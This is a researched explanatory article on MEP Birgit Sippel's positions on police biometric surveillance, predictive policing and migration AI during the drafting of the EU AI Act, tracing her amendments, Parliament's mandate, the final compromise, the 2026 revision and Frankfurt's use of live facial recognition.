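# Birgit Sippel on biometric surveillance and police AI in the EU AI Act

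## Who is Birgit Sippel, and what did Parliament say about police AI in 2021?

Birgit Sippel (born 1960) is a German Social Democrat who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2009. She works mainly on home affairs, including policing, asylum, data protection and the rights of suspects. Through that work she joined the debate over how far European police may use artificial intelligence, especially whether they may use it to recognise faces in the street. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, now sets those rules. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024.

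Sippel joined the Social Democratic Party (SPD) in 1982 and the metalworkers' union IG Metall a year later, and served as an employee representative. From 1994 to 2004 she sat on the city council of Arnsberg in North Rhine-Westphalia. In the European Parliament she belongs to the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group, and to the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). She became the group's coordinator on that committee after her re-election in 2014.

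The group re-elected her as coordinator in 2022, for the third time in a row, according to *Birgit Sippel*, a short biography from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog. From 2020 she was also vice-chair of Parliament's temporary special committee on artificial intelligence. She is probably still coordinator, though the evidence is thin. The S&D Group's undated profile, *SIPPEL Birgit*, lists her as coordinator, but it also lists her on a Maghreb delegation that does not appear on her current Parliament page, so the profile may be out of date. Eurojust's *Visit of S&D Members of the European Parliament's LIBE Committee* (2026) places her among the group's LIBE members on 1 September 2026 but does not give anyone's role.

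### What a coordinator decides, and how an EU law comes about

A coordinator leads a political group's work in one committee. The coordinators of all the groups meet to prepare the committee's decisions and decide which group writes each report. Within their own group, a coordinator has a large say in who takes on a file and what line the group recommends before a vote. The committee may let the coordinators decide procedural matters, but it must adopt reports and amendments itself. Coordinators cannot order colleagues to vote a certain way, because members of the European Parliament vote as individuals. The post gives a coordinator influence over many files, including some they never write or speak about.

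An ordinary EU law begins as a proposal from the Commission. Parliament sends the proposal to a committee, which appoints a rapporteur to draft and negotiate Parliament's text, while the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the work for them. Committee members propose amendments and vote on them. The resulting text becomes Parliament's negotiating mandate once the full Parliament has accepted or changed it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, works out its own position. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then meet with the Commission behind closed doors, in what is called a trilogue, until they agree on a text or give up. Any deal they reach is provisional until Parliament and the Council have each voted for the same wording.

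These stages differ greatly in how much they reveal about what a single member wanted. Amendments list the members who proposed them, plenary debates have a verbatim record, and Parliament publishes every member's vote in a roll call, but trilogues leave few such records.

### Real-time and retrospective identification

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, usually without their involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The software converts a face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers on file, and reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold. Real-time systems do this as people pass the camera. One at a station entrance, for example, compares every commuter with a list of wanted persons and alerts an officer to a match within seconds. Retrospective systems search recorded footage later. A week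 after a phone theft on a tram, for instance, police might take a still of the thief from the tram's footage and compare it with their photographs of past suspects. An airport passport gate is narrower because it only compares a traveller with the picture in their own passport.

Campaigners also use the term "biometric mass surveillance" for the use of such systems on people in public without individual suspicion. The term is not a legal category in the AI Act, but it dominated the 2021 debate.

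### The resolution of 6 October 2021

Parliament took its first detailed position on police AI outside the procedure just described. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member of the S&D group, wrote an own-initiative report for LIBE, meaning one that Parliament draws up without a Commission proposal. The resulting resolution was not binding. The Commission had to respond to it but did not have to propose legislation. The resolution mattered because the AI Act proposal was half a year old, Parliament had not yet settled its position on it, and both camps treated the vote as a rehearsal for that decision.

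In paragraph 27 of the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), members called for a moratorium on police systems that identify people by their faces, except to identify victims of crime. The moratorium was to last until the technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, the results were free of bias, the legal framework provided strict safeguards and democratic oversight, and empirical evidence showed that the technology was necessary and proportionate. The wording does not limit the moratorium to live cameras, so it also covered retrospective searches. In paragraph 31, members called for a ban on any police processing of biometric data, including facial images, "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". They also wanted a permanent ban on automated recognition of gait, voice, fingerprints and other features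 in public, whether or not it led to mass surveillance.

Some of the reporting conflated Parliament's position on facial recognition with its position on other biometric features. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021) applies to faces, in its headline, a demand that Parliament made without reservation only for the other features. For faces, the demand depended on what counts as mass surveillance, which the resolution does not define. Members wrote that mass surveillance by AI is "by definition" neither necessary nor proportionate, but a government that considers its own use of cameras necessary and proportionate can conclude from this that it is not engaged in mass surveillance.

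On predictive policing, Parliament opposed the use of AI to identify people likely to commit a crime based on past behaviour, group membership, location or similar characteristics. The members argued that such software finds correlations but cannot establish causes or reliably predict what an individual will do. They also cited a LIBE visit to the United States in February 2020, when the police departments of New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, said they had phased out their programmes as ineffective and discriminatory. Both departments had turned to community policing, which the members credited with a fall in crime. This claim is weak because it infers a cause from a sequence of events, a fault similar to the one the members found in the software.

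The members wanted to ban police from using private face databases. They cited Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion pictures from social networks and other websites, a practice the members considered illegal. They wanted member states to require police to disclose whether they used it. They also called for a compulsory assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before any police or court AI went into service, and a ban on AI that proposes judicial decisions.

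### The dispute

Parliament's largest group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), opposed the passages on predictive policing and facial recognition. Its members tabled amendments to paragraphs 24 (predictive policing), 27 (the moratorium) and 31 (the ban), according to Parltrack, a site that compiles Parliament's records. Parliament rejected them on 5 October, as Mangin reported in *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*.

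The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021) records the EPP's case in the debate of 4 October. Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian who spoke for the group, said that criminals had already moved their business online and that police needed the full potential of AI to follow them, including facial recognition in public spaces. He argued that lawmakers should judge each use in context by its necessity and proportionality, with limits on time and place, democratic oversight and, where needed, prior legal authorisation. Javier Zarzalejos of Spain also preferred guarantees to absolute prohibitions, and pointed to the requirement of prior judicial authorisation in his group's amendments. Tomislav Sokol of Croatia named the cases he had in mind: a missing child, a specific and immediate terrorist threat, and the search for someone suspected of a serious crime.

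Ylva Johansson, the home affairs commissioner, took a position close to the EPP's and gave the most concrete examples. She said police in one German state had seized 3,000 terabytes of data in child abuse investigations in a single year, more than one officer could look through in 2,000 years. After the murder of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries, camera systems had helped police stop the suspects within the hour. Both are good arguments for giving police software but weak ones for scanning faces in public, since the first concerns files police already held and the second relied on part of a car's registration number. Fabienne Keller, a French liberal, gave a better example when she said facial recognition had helped investigators identify and find suspects after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Because investigators used it after the attacks, this counts against the moratorium more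 than against a ban on live scanning.

Vitanov, who had opened the debate as rapporteur, had raised two objections to facial recognition. The first was that the systems make mistakes, more often with people of colour, which leads to the arrest of innocent people. The second was that recognition in public places takes away people's anonymity in a crowd, and that people who know this may stay away from strikes and demonstrations. Brando Benifei, who spoke for the S&D group, applied the argument to the AI Act and asked Parliament to delete every exception to the Commission's proposed ban on live identification by police.

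The objection from error is stronger than it first looks, because even a small error rate per face can make almost all alerts false. If 100,000 people pass a station camera in a day, one of them is on the wanted list, and the software wrongly matches one face in a thousand, the police will receive about a hundred false alerts and at most one correct one. Breyer, Vitanov, Ernst and colleagues (2021) wrote of false alarm rates of up to 99% in an open letter to fellow members, *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* They added that live biometric surveillance had not prevented a single terrorist attack, and called the EPP's procedural requirements a fig leaf.

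Johansson answered that an expert must confirm every match before anyone acts on it, and that accuracy had risen considerably in recent years. Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak conservative, asked for an honest comparison between the errors of algorithms and those of the people they would replace. These are reasonable answers to the first objection, and Parliament in effect conceded this by calling for a moratorium that would end once the systems were good enough and the safeguards were in place. They don't answer the second objection, because a camera that never errs threatens the anonymity of a demonstration more than one that often does, so only a ban would address it.

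Parliament adopted the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. According to Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, the EPP voted against it with seven exceptions, while the S&D, the liberal Renew group and the Greens voted unanimously in favour.

### Sippel's own part

There is little record of Sippel's involvement in this file. She did not speak in the debate on 4 October or add a written statement to its record. The S&D speakers were Vitanov, Benifei and the Spanish MEP Ibán García del Blanco, and their statements should not be attributed to her. Rogal reports that the whole group voted in favour, which would include Sippel if she voted. His account is good evidence of her position but not proof, since he gives the majority as 71 when the official count puts it at 129.

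She also did not sign the open letter, which had 25 signatories. Five were S&D members, including two of her SPD colleagues, Evelyne Gebhardt and Tiemo Wölken. Little can be inferred from her not signing, since the great majority of the group did not sign either and, according to Rogal, none of them broke ranks two days later.

No text from the committee stage can be attributed to Sippel with confidence. Parltrack's *13 Amendments of Katarina Barley related to 2020/2016(INI)* contains a proposal from Barley, another SPD member, for a moratorium on facial recognition in "specific law enforcement operations" and a ban on its use in public outside them. On a plain reading, this fell short of a complete ban, because police could have used the technology in such operations once the moratorium ended. The listing does not show who else signed the proposal, so crediting it to Sippel would be a guess.

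The texts she put her name to in those years were about AI in general. In June 2020 she tabled amendments in LIBE to a different report, on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Birgit Sippel related to 2020/2012(INL)* contains the wording. She wanted the committee to state that "there is a difference between ethics and law", and that ethical principles for AI should complement the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

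## What did Sippel want the AI Act to forbid?

There is little record of Sippel in the debate of 2021, but her name is on hundreds of proposed changes to the AI Act. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by risk. Article 5 listed the practices it would ban. A much longer list of high-risk uses would stay legal if the systems met requirements for things such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Commission put most police AI on the high-risk list, including software that predicts crime and tools meant to detect lies or emotions.

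The Commission's proposed ban on facial recognition by the police was narrow. Article 5(1)(d) prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, except when strictly necessary for one of three purposes: looking for specific victims of crime, including missing children; acting against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and searching for suspects in serious crimes, which the Commission defined through the list of offences for the European arrest warrant. A court or independent authority had to approve each use in advance, except in urgent cases, and each member state could decide whether to allow these uses. The Commission conceded in a recital, which the liberal members Melchior and Toom (2024) reproduce in their amendments, that the technology would be necessary and proportionate "to highly varying degrees" for the different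 offences.

The ban did not touch retrospective searches, and it did not apply to shops, stadiums or anyone else outside law enforcement.

Article 83 dealt with systems already in use. Its first paragraph exempted AI in the EU's large-scale information systems from the whole Act if it went into service before the Act had applied for a year. These databases include the Schengen Information System (SIS), which holds alerts on wanted and missing people, the Visa Information System (VIS), and Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints. The exemption ended only if a change to the law governing a database significantly altered the AI's design or purpose. The second paragraph exempted every other high-risk system already in use until someone changed it significantly, so a police force could have kept using an old risk-assessment program for years.

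### How far the 441 amendments are hers

Members of the two lead committees, LIBE and the internal market committee, tabled some 3,000 amendments and debated them on 30 June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. Parltrack's *441 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists those with Sippel's name on them, dated 13 June 2022.

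The figure exaggerates her authorship. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023) shows that Sippel signed with two teams of Social Democrats, one led by Brando Benifei and the other by Petar Vitanov. One of those two men is always the first signatory on police biometrics. Because both teams amended the same passages, many of the 441 amendments are near duplicates, and some pairs are slightly inconsistent. The amendments are good evidence of what she was prepared to support, but not of what she wrote.

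### Faces

Amendment 1244 went furthest. Vitanov, Sippel, Bettina Vollath, Tsvetelina Penkova, Juan Fernando López Aguilar and Paul Tang proposed replacing the Commission's wording with a ban on selling, putting into service or using remote biometric identification systems "that are or may be used" in publicly or privately accessible spaces, or online. Their text left out the three exceptions. It also left out the words "real-time" and "for the purpose of law enforcement", so the ban would have covered searches of recorded footage and systems run by private companies.

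Amendment 1237, which Sippel signed with Benifei and seven others, also removed the exceptions and extended the ban to private and online spaces. Parltrack's text runs deleted and new words together, so it is unclear whether the amended ban still applied only to live systems and only to the police.

Both teams also proposed deleting each exception in separate amendments (1246, 1257 and 1272 from Vitanov's team, 1252, 1265 and 1277 from Benifei's), along with the paragraphs on safeguards and authorisation, which would have had no purpose without the exceptions. Members of several other groups agreed with Sippel on deleting the exception for missing children and other victims. Ten identical amendments proposed this, and their signatories included members of the Left, the Greens and Renew, as well as Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group. Three Swedish members of the EPP (Jörgen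 Warborn, Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé) instead proposed deleting the ban itself in amendment 1230.

Two further amendments concerned biometric databases. Amendment 1288 would have banned anyone from building them by untargeted scraping of social media or surveillance footage, and amendment 1316 would have banned police from using private facial recognition databases. Together they would have outlawed Clearview AI's method and European police use of the company's database. Vitanov and Benifei signed both amendments, along with Sippel, Vollath, Penkova, López Aguilar, Tang and Maria Grapini. Marina Kaljurand also signed 1288.

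Amendment 3060, also under Sippel's name, would have kept "real-time" and "post" identification on the list of high-risk uses, including in border surveillance. This fits badly with a complete ban, which would have made that entry pointless. The signatories most likely wanted strict conditions for any uses the ban did not cover.

### Predictions, emotions and borders

The Commission treated crime prediction as high-risk, so police could use it under conditions. Amendment 1222, from Benifei's team, would have moved it to Article 5, banning "individual or place-based risk assessments" of whether someone will offend or reoffend, and predictions of crime from profiling, personality traits or past offences. Amendment 1307, from Vitanov's team with Kaljurand and Grapini, also covered any data analysis of groups or locations to predict offences. It would have outlawed software that only ranks streets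 by the likelihood of a burglary, even if the software contained no personal data. The accompanying recitals, amendments 440 and 442, justified the ban by the risk of discrimination and the presumption of innocence. That reasoning is persuasive for predictions about a person but much weaker for a map of burglaries, where the concern has to be how officers then treat the people who live on the marked streets.

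The Commission's text also classed emotion recognition as high-risk when police or border authorities used it. Amendment 1225, which Sippel signed with Vitanov, Vollath, Penkova, López Aguilar, Kaljurand and Tang, would have banned AI polygraphs and similar tools for detecting a person's emotional state or trustworthiness. Amendment 1395, from Benifei's team, named emotion recognition systems explicitly. Neither amendment was limited to the police. The scientific case for them, set out in the recital in amendment 460, was that the same emotion does not reliably produce the same facial movements, and that expressions vary across cultures and even within one person.

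On migration the Commission again relied on high-risk rules. Sippel signed three bans with Vitanov's team, and amendments 1399 to 1401 repeat them almost word for word:

- Amendment 1322 would have stopped authorities from using AI to profile people who enter or intend to enter a member state, or to rate them as a security, health or irregular migration risk. The only exception was for identifying a person's need for care and support.
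- Amendment 1328 would have banned forecasts of migration where they served to prevent border crossings or would foreseeably lead to that.
- Amendment 1332 would have banned AI that helps officials decide whether someone qualifies for asylum, a visa or a residence permit.

The last of these was the most sweeping, because it covered software that only assists an official who makes the decision.

Amendment 2943 would have deleted Article 83, so existing AI in SIS, VIS and Eurodac, and existing police systems elsewhere, would have had to comply like any new product. The Commission wanted officials to take the Act's requirements "into account, where applicable" when they evaluated these databases. As a fallback, amendment 2953 would have changed this wording so that the requirements "shall apply" in those evaluations.

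### What police would have had to disclose

Under a new article in Amendment 1153, anyone subject to a decision with legal effects that rested on an AI system's output would receive an explanation of the system's role, its logic, the weight of the main parameters and the data about that person. The same article prohibited police and courts from using AI that its supplier treats as closed or proprietary. The reason given in Amendment 638 was that the police, the courts and independent auditors must be able to examine how a system reaches its results. A defendant can hardly challenge a match in court if the method is the manufacturer's trade secret.

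Amendment 2072 would have required users of high-risk AI systems to inform people when the systems make or help make decisions about them. The Commission's text contained no such duty. Because the amendment made no exception for covert investigations, it would have caused real difficulties for detectives. Amendments 2617 and 2622 would have put public authorities' use of any AI system on a public EU register. Amendment 2262 cut words from Article 52(1), which requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI. The cut probably removed the exemption for crime-fighting systems, though Parltrack's text does not show which words were cut.

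### The speech of 8 November 2022

Sippel made her case in person on 8 November 2022, at an event in Parliament with Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of 76 organisations that campaigned against biometric mass surveillance. Greens/EFA's *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022) announced the event for that date and listed her among ten co-hosts from four political groups. Silicon Republic's *EU lawmakers are calling for a full ban on biometric surveillance* (2022) confirmed the date two days later.

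At an event moderated by Breyer, a German Pirate Party member, Sippel asked for a ban on biometric surveillance systems and for the deletion of the "loophole in Article 83", which initially left SIS, VIS and Eurodac outside the law. Others had spoken of such surveillance as a future to avoid, and she objected that it was already happening. She said AI must not "automate and normalise a culture of suspicion against persons", and that "even if we could have systems without any error rates, we cannot accept them." These quotes come from Breyer's press release, *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*. According to the release, the next speech in the recording starts just under five minutes after hers, so the few sentences it quotes are an ally's selection from a longer speech.

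Silicon Republic reported that the members and the organisations had agreed not to support an AI Act without a ban. Breyer more cautiously described "several commitments" to that effect and did not attribute any to Sippel.

Sippel rejected even error-free systems, so she was objecting to the scanning itself, not to the errors Vitanov had raised in 2021. An example with invented figures shows how much improving accuracy can achieve. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera in a day and 20 of them are wanted. The software wrongly matches 0.1% of the people who are not on the list and recognises 90% of those who are. It will produce about 100 false alerts (99,980 × 0.001) and 18 correct ones (20 × 0.9), and it will miss two wanted people. Only about 15% of the alerts will be correct.

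If the manufacturer cuts the false-match rate to 0.01%, the false alerts fall to ten and almost two thirds of the alerts are correct. A perfect system would produce 20 alerts, all correct, and would end the complaint about errors. But however accurate the software is, it still measures and compares the faces of 99,980 people whom nobody is looking for, and Sippel objected to that.

For a single search, a defender of the cameras could fairly say that a system which instantly deletes every non-match does nothing worse than a constable who stands at the station with a photograph and looks at everybody. The comparison fails for a permanent system, because constables are expensive, get tired and forget most of the faces they see, and those limits have always kept this kind of search rare.

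Her argument is less convincing against retrospective searches, which amendment 1244 would also have banned. The recital in amendment 447 stated that there is "little difference" in impact between live and later use. That is true if police run a month of footage from a city square through the software to see who was there, but not if they compare a still of a thief with photographs of past suspects, because then they begin with a crime and a particular person.

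### Missing children and imminent attacks

The case for exceptions is strongest when the police know whom they are looking for and have very little time. If someone abducts a child, a judge could authorise a search for two faces in one city's stations for one night. A false match would lead to a short conversation with a passer-by, whereas the child could die if a sighting were missed. If police have a photograph of a man who plans to attack a station that day, their alternatives are to close it or to check everyone's papers, and both intrude more on the public than a camera does. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the EPP, defended his group's amendments in June 2023 as a way to allow AI "in very targeted situations", Agence Europe reported.

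Breyer quotes no reply from Sippel to either example. The amendments she signed removed the exception for missing children without offering a narrower one. The closest answer is a recital in amendment 456, which cites research that found face recognition considerably less reliable on children than on adults. This weakens the example of missing children, but it is an argument about error, which she had said was not what mattered, and it does not apply to an adult attacker.

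Other opponents of the exceptions did respond. At the November event Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, warned that governments always claim good intentions for these tools and that their use of them differs little from that of authoritarian states. Vitanov told Parliament in June 2023 that people who want to hide will succeed and innocent people will suffer. His argument has some force when police are looking for a careful terrorist, but almost none when they are looking for a lost child, who isn't trying to hide.

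A better answer follows from Sippel's phrase about a culture of suspicion. Police can search the stations tonight only if the cameras and software are already in place, and tomorrow they can load a different list of people. An exception for rare emergencies thus requires permanent equipment, and how it is used then depends on the restraint of whoever controls it. This is a serious reason to refuse the exceptions, but supporters of a complete ban ought to admit that in some cases the technology would have found the child.

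### The mandate of 14 June 2023

The S&D group and the Greens needed the liberals for a majority. Dragoș Tudorache, the Renew co-rapporteur, had opposed the ban earlier in the negotiations but came to support it, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. The groups then wrote compromise texts for the committees. Under the draft voting list, if a compromise was adopted, the individual amendments on the same passage fell, so the committees never had to vote on amendments 1237 or 1244 in the form Sippel had signed.

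The bans in the resulting mandate appear in summaries by Pingen (2023), in *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*, and by Aszódi, in *EU Parliament vote on AI Act*, a statement from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Sippel got most of what she had asked for on policing and very little on migration:

| What Sippel's amendments demanded | Parliament's mandate |
|---|---|
| No live identification, without exceptions (1237, 1244) | Ban without exceptions in publicly accessible spaces |
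| No retrospective identification (1244) | Ban, except for prosecuting serious crimes with a court's approval |
| No predictive policing (1222, 1307) | Ban where it relies on profiling people |
| No emotion recognition (1225, 1395) | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education |
| No scraping for biometric databases (1288) | Ban on untargeted scraping of facial images |
| No AI for profiling migrants, preventing crossings or assessing asylum claims (1322, 1328, 1332) | No ban; high-risk rules instead |
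| Deletion of Article 83 (2943) | A transition period for existing databases |
| Public register of authorities' AI (2617, 2622) | Register for high-risk systems |
| Right to complain through an organisation (2778, 2781) | Not included |

The exception for retrospective searches was the largest concession on facial recognition. It is easier to defend than the exceptions Parliament refused, since police would have needed a judge's approval and could have used it only for serious crimes. The gap on migration matters more for Sippel's argument, because if it is wrong to treat every commuter as a suspect, it is hard to see why a state may score every visa applicant as a possible threat. Aszódi criticised Parliament for leaving out the people who most needed protection.

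Parliament's mandate also contains some of the wording she had signed, almost unchanged. The Commission had used Article 16 of the EU treaty, which covers data protection, as the legal basis only for the rules on live police identification. Amendment 324 extended that basis to the whole regulation, on the ground that AI relies on large volumes of personal data. The mandate has a similar recital (European Parliament, 2024).

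The EPP had long opposed the ban on live identification, as Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote* noted. In the plenary, the EPP made a last attempt to restore exceptions, but a majority voted it down. Parliament then adopted the mandate by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and negotiations with the member states began the same evening, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

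## How did Sippel judge the final compromise, and what has happened since?

Sippel voted for the final AI Act on 13 March 2024, although it allows police to use the live facial recognition she had wanted to ban. She appears not to have publicly explained that vote or judged the compromise. Her view of the biometric rules therefore has to be inferred, and the vote is weak evidence for it.

### The deal of 8 December 2023

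The governments wanted exceptions for live identification, but Parliament's mandate had none. Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, later told Parliament that the last trilogue took 38 hours and was the longest in the EU's history. The compromise banned live identification with three exceptions. This was much closer to the Commission's original proposal than to Parliament's mandate, though the conditions were tighter than the Commission had suggested.

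The European Parliament's press service described the exceptions as narrow. According to its press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, police may use live identification to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and present terrorist threat, and to find people suspected of listed crimes such as murder, rape and armed robbery. A judge must approve the use beforehand, and it must be limited in time and place.

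The legal text, which negotiators settled over the following weeks, is broader in places. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the version Parliament adopted, also allows police to look for missing people who are not victims of a crime. Police may act against an imminent threat to anyone's life or physical safety, and against a terrorist attack that is foreseeable but not yet imminent. An independent administrative authority can give approval instead of a judge.

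A police force can use these exceptions only if its member state has passed a law permitting them, and that law may set stricter limits. The force must then assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system. For each search it needs an authorisation that covers a particular period, area and target, and it may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person it is looking for. In an emergency officers can start at once, but they must apply for authorisation within 24 hours. If this is refused, they must stop and delete everything they collected. The force must also report each use to the data protection authority.

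These conditions improve on the Commission's 2021 proposal, which would have allowed searches for suspects in 32 categories of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Act reduces the categories to 16 and raises the threshold to four years. But police may still scan everyone in a public place to find one person, which Sippel had rejected in principle. The ban also applies only to law enforcement. Shops and stadiums remain subject to general data protection law, whereas the amendments she signed would also have covered private and online spaces.

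### Searching old footage

Parliament lost more on retrospective searches. Its mandate would have allowed them only for prosecuting serious crimes and with a court's approval. The press release still referred to people convicted or suspected of "a serious crime", but Article 26(10) of the Act refers only to a criminal offence. Police can ask for authorisation up to 48 hours after they begin a search. They need no authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence.

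Under the mandate, police could not have run a picture of the thief who stole the phone on the tram through a face database, because stealing a phone is hardly a serious crime. The Act lets them do so without asking a judge, which seems defensible for one picture of one thief.

A search that starts from footage of a crowd is the harder case. The Act forbids police to use retrospective identification "in an untargeted way" with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person. After a riot, however, police could cite an offence while holding hours of footage of thousands of people who had nothing to do with it. Courts will probably have to decide whether searching all their faces counts as targeted.

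The line between live and retrospective use is also vague. A search still counts as live after a short delay, so that police cannot avoid the stricter rules by waiting a few minutes, but the Act does not define how long the delay must be before the weaker rules apply. According to a recital Sippel had signed, the two uses have almost the same impact. If she was right, a police force that waits until the evening gets much the same result with fewer safeguards.

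### Police, borders and the EU databases

Many of the other concessions concerned police and migration authorities. Parliament's mandate would have banned emotion recognition in policing and at borders, but the final ban covers only workplaces and schools. Border guards may still use AI lie detectors, subject to the high-risk rules. The Act bans predictive policing that assesses individuals *solely* on the basis of profiling or personality traits. It does not ban programs that also use other information, or programs that rank streets by the likelihood of burglary.

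Police and migration authorities must register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Sippel had wanted a public register of all AI used by the authorities. Two people must normally confirm a biometric match separately, but this rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of the three migration bans she had signed made it into the law. In the plenary debate, Jean-Lin Lacapelle, a French member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, welcomed this. He singled out the left's "scandalous" wish to prohibit forecasts of irregular border crossings, which amendment 1328 would have banned in many cases.

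Sippel got about half of what she wanted on the large-scale EU information systems. She had wanted to delete Article 83, which permanently exempted AI already in use in these databases. It remained in the final Act as Article 111, but with a deadline. AI that goes into service in the databases before August 2027 must comply by the end of 2030, including AI in ETIAS, the EU's system for screening travellers who do not need a visa. Other high-risk systems that public authorities already use must comply by August 2030. Until these deadlines, authorities can keep using systems that do not meet the Act's standards to make decisions about travellers and asylum seekers.

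| Sippel's demand | Parliament's mandate | The Act, including the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| No live identification | Ban without exceptions in public places | Police may use it for three purposes, with authorisation |
| No retrospective identification | Only for serious crimes, with a court's approval | Any offence; no approval needed to identify a first suspect |
| No predictive policing, including of places | Ban where it relies on profiling | Ban only where it relies solely on profiling or personality traits |
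| No emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education |
| No scraping of faces for databases | Ban on untargeted scraping | Ban on untargeted scraping |
| No AI for profiling migrants or assessing asylum claims | High-risk rules | High-risk rules |
| No special treatment for EU databases | Transition period | Existing systems must comply by the end of 2030 |

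### The vote of 13 March 2024

Sippel did not speak when Parliament debated the result the day before the vote. Petar Vitanov, with whom she had signed the most far-reaching amendment on facial recognition, defended the deal for the S&D group. He said Parliament had secured "stricter safeguards on the use of RBI [remote biometric identification] systems" and blamed any shortcomings on the Council. Brando Benifei, the group's co-rapporteur, praised the limits on crime prediction and emotion recognition. He did not mention facial recognition in the street, although he had signed amendments in June 2022 to delete every exception that allowed it. His liberal counterpart, Dragoș Tudorache, said the Act "absolutely" had the right safeguards against abuse by governments.

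The European Parliament's record of the debate shows that others who had opposed the exceptions disagreed about whether the safeguards were enough. Svenja Hahn said the negotiators had failed to win a ban on live surveillance against the member states, but had secured important legal hurdles to its use. She had been harsher in January, when Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported that her party, the German FDP, opposed the biometric rules as drafted. Patrick Breyer argued that the Act merely regulated in detail how governments could introduce a surveillance state. Cornelia Ernst of the Left said a long list of exceptions had hollowed out the ban, and objected to the lack of bans in the area of migration. *EU AI Act* (2023), published by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) the day after the deal, acknowledged some gains for fundamental rights but said the Act as a whole fell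 short.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, made probably the best case for voting yes. He said the law was weaker than Parliament had wanted but much better than no regulation at all. Before the Act, no EU law dealt specifically with police facial recognition, and a government could rely on general data protection rules and its own police law. A defeat would have kept that situation in place at least until after the European elections in June. He was less convincing when he said that indiscriminate mass surveillance was no longer possible, because a camera searching for one missing person still has to scan everybody who walks past.

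Parliament passed the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Minutes of proceedings* (2024) list Sippel among those in favour, and she did not correct her vote afterwards. Breyer and Ernst voted against, and Hahn abstained. In the S&D group, 129 members voted for the Act and none against, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The group's only abstention was Maria Grapini, who had signed several of the same amendments as Sippel.

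On the day she voted for the AI Act, Sippel abstained on the European Media Freedom Act, along with three other German Social Democrats, while most of her group voted in favour. She was evidently willing to withhold her support from a negotiated law, which makes it more likely that she voted for the AI Act because she thought it worth having, and not just out of group discipline. Her vote does not show that she approved of the rules on facial recognition, because members voted once on the whole agreement, which also covered chatbots, medical software and hiring.

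It is unclear whether Sippel joined in the promise, made at the Reclaim Your Face event in November 2022, not to support an AI Act without a ban, so it would be unfair to say that she broke her word. But she did vote for a law that permits what she had said "we cannot accept", and an explanation from her would have been useful.

In *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet*, Sippel's party colleagues Marvi and Zorn (2023) regretted on behalf of the SPD group in the Bundestag that the deal did not completely ban live identification, but said it had prevented mass surveillance. A few weeks later, in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act*, they called for the Act's adoption as a protection against discrimination and broad surveillance. Both are national politicians who had no part in the European Parliament's negotiations, and Sippel may or may not share their views.

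### The revision of 2026

Two years later the EU amended the Act through the "digital omnibus", which the Commission presented as a way to cut red tape. In *Themen der Plenarwoche*, her newsletter for the plenary week of 15 to 18 June, Sippel (2026) reported that the SPD's members of the European Parliament objected to the deal because it went beyond simplification and favoured large parts of industry. Manufacturers covered by the EU's machinery rules would be partly exempt from the AI Act, and the delegation expected more complexity, legal uncertainty and weaker consumer protection.

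The delegation welcomed a new ban on "nudifier" apps, which use AI to undress or sexualise people in pictures. In the end it supported the compromise because the Act was important and it wanted the revised rules to take effect quickly. In the same newsletter it announced that it would vote against the new EU law on deportations, also the result of a trilogue, so it did not support such deals automatically.

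The newsletter does not mention biometric identification. The revision apparently left the exceptions for live facial recognition alone, but it postponed the high-risk rules for police systems, including the duty to seek authorisation for a retrospective search, from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, police who search old footage must follow national law and the EU's general data protection rules for law enforcement, but not the additional safeguards that Parliament negotiated in 2023. For someone with Sippel's views, this is a worse defect than the relief for machine makers, so its omission from the newsletter is odd.

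### Frankfurt

Germany has begun to use the exceptions. The state of Hesse changed its police law at the end of 2024, and since July 2025 its police have run live facial recognition on cameras in the Bahnhofsviertel, the district around Frankfurt's central station. Hesse was the first German state to do this as part of regular police work. Officers need a judge's order to search for a particular person, such as a missing child or someone they suspect of planning an attack. They load a picture of the person, the software compares it with the faces of passers-by, and an officer checks any match.

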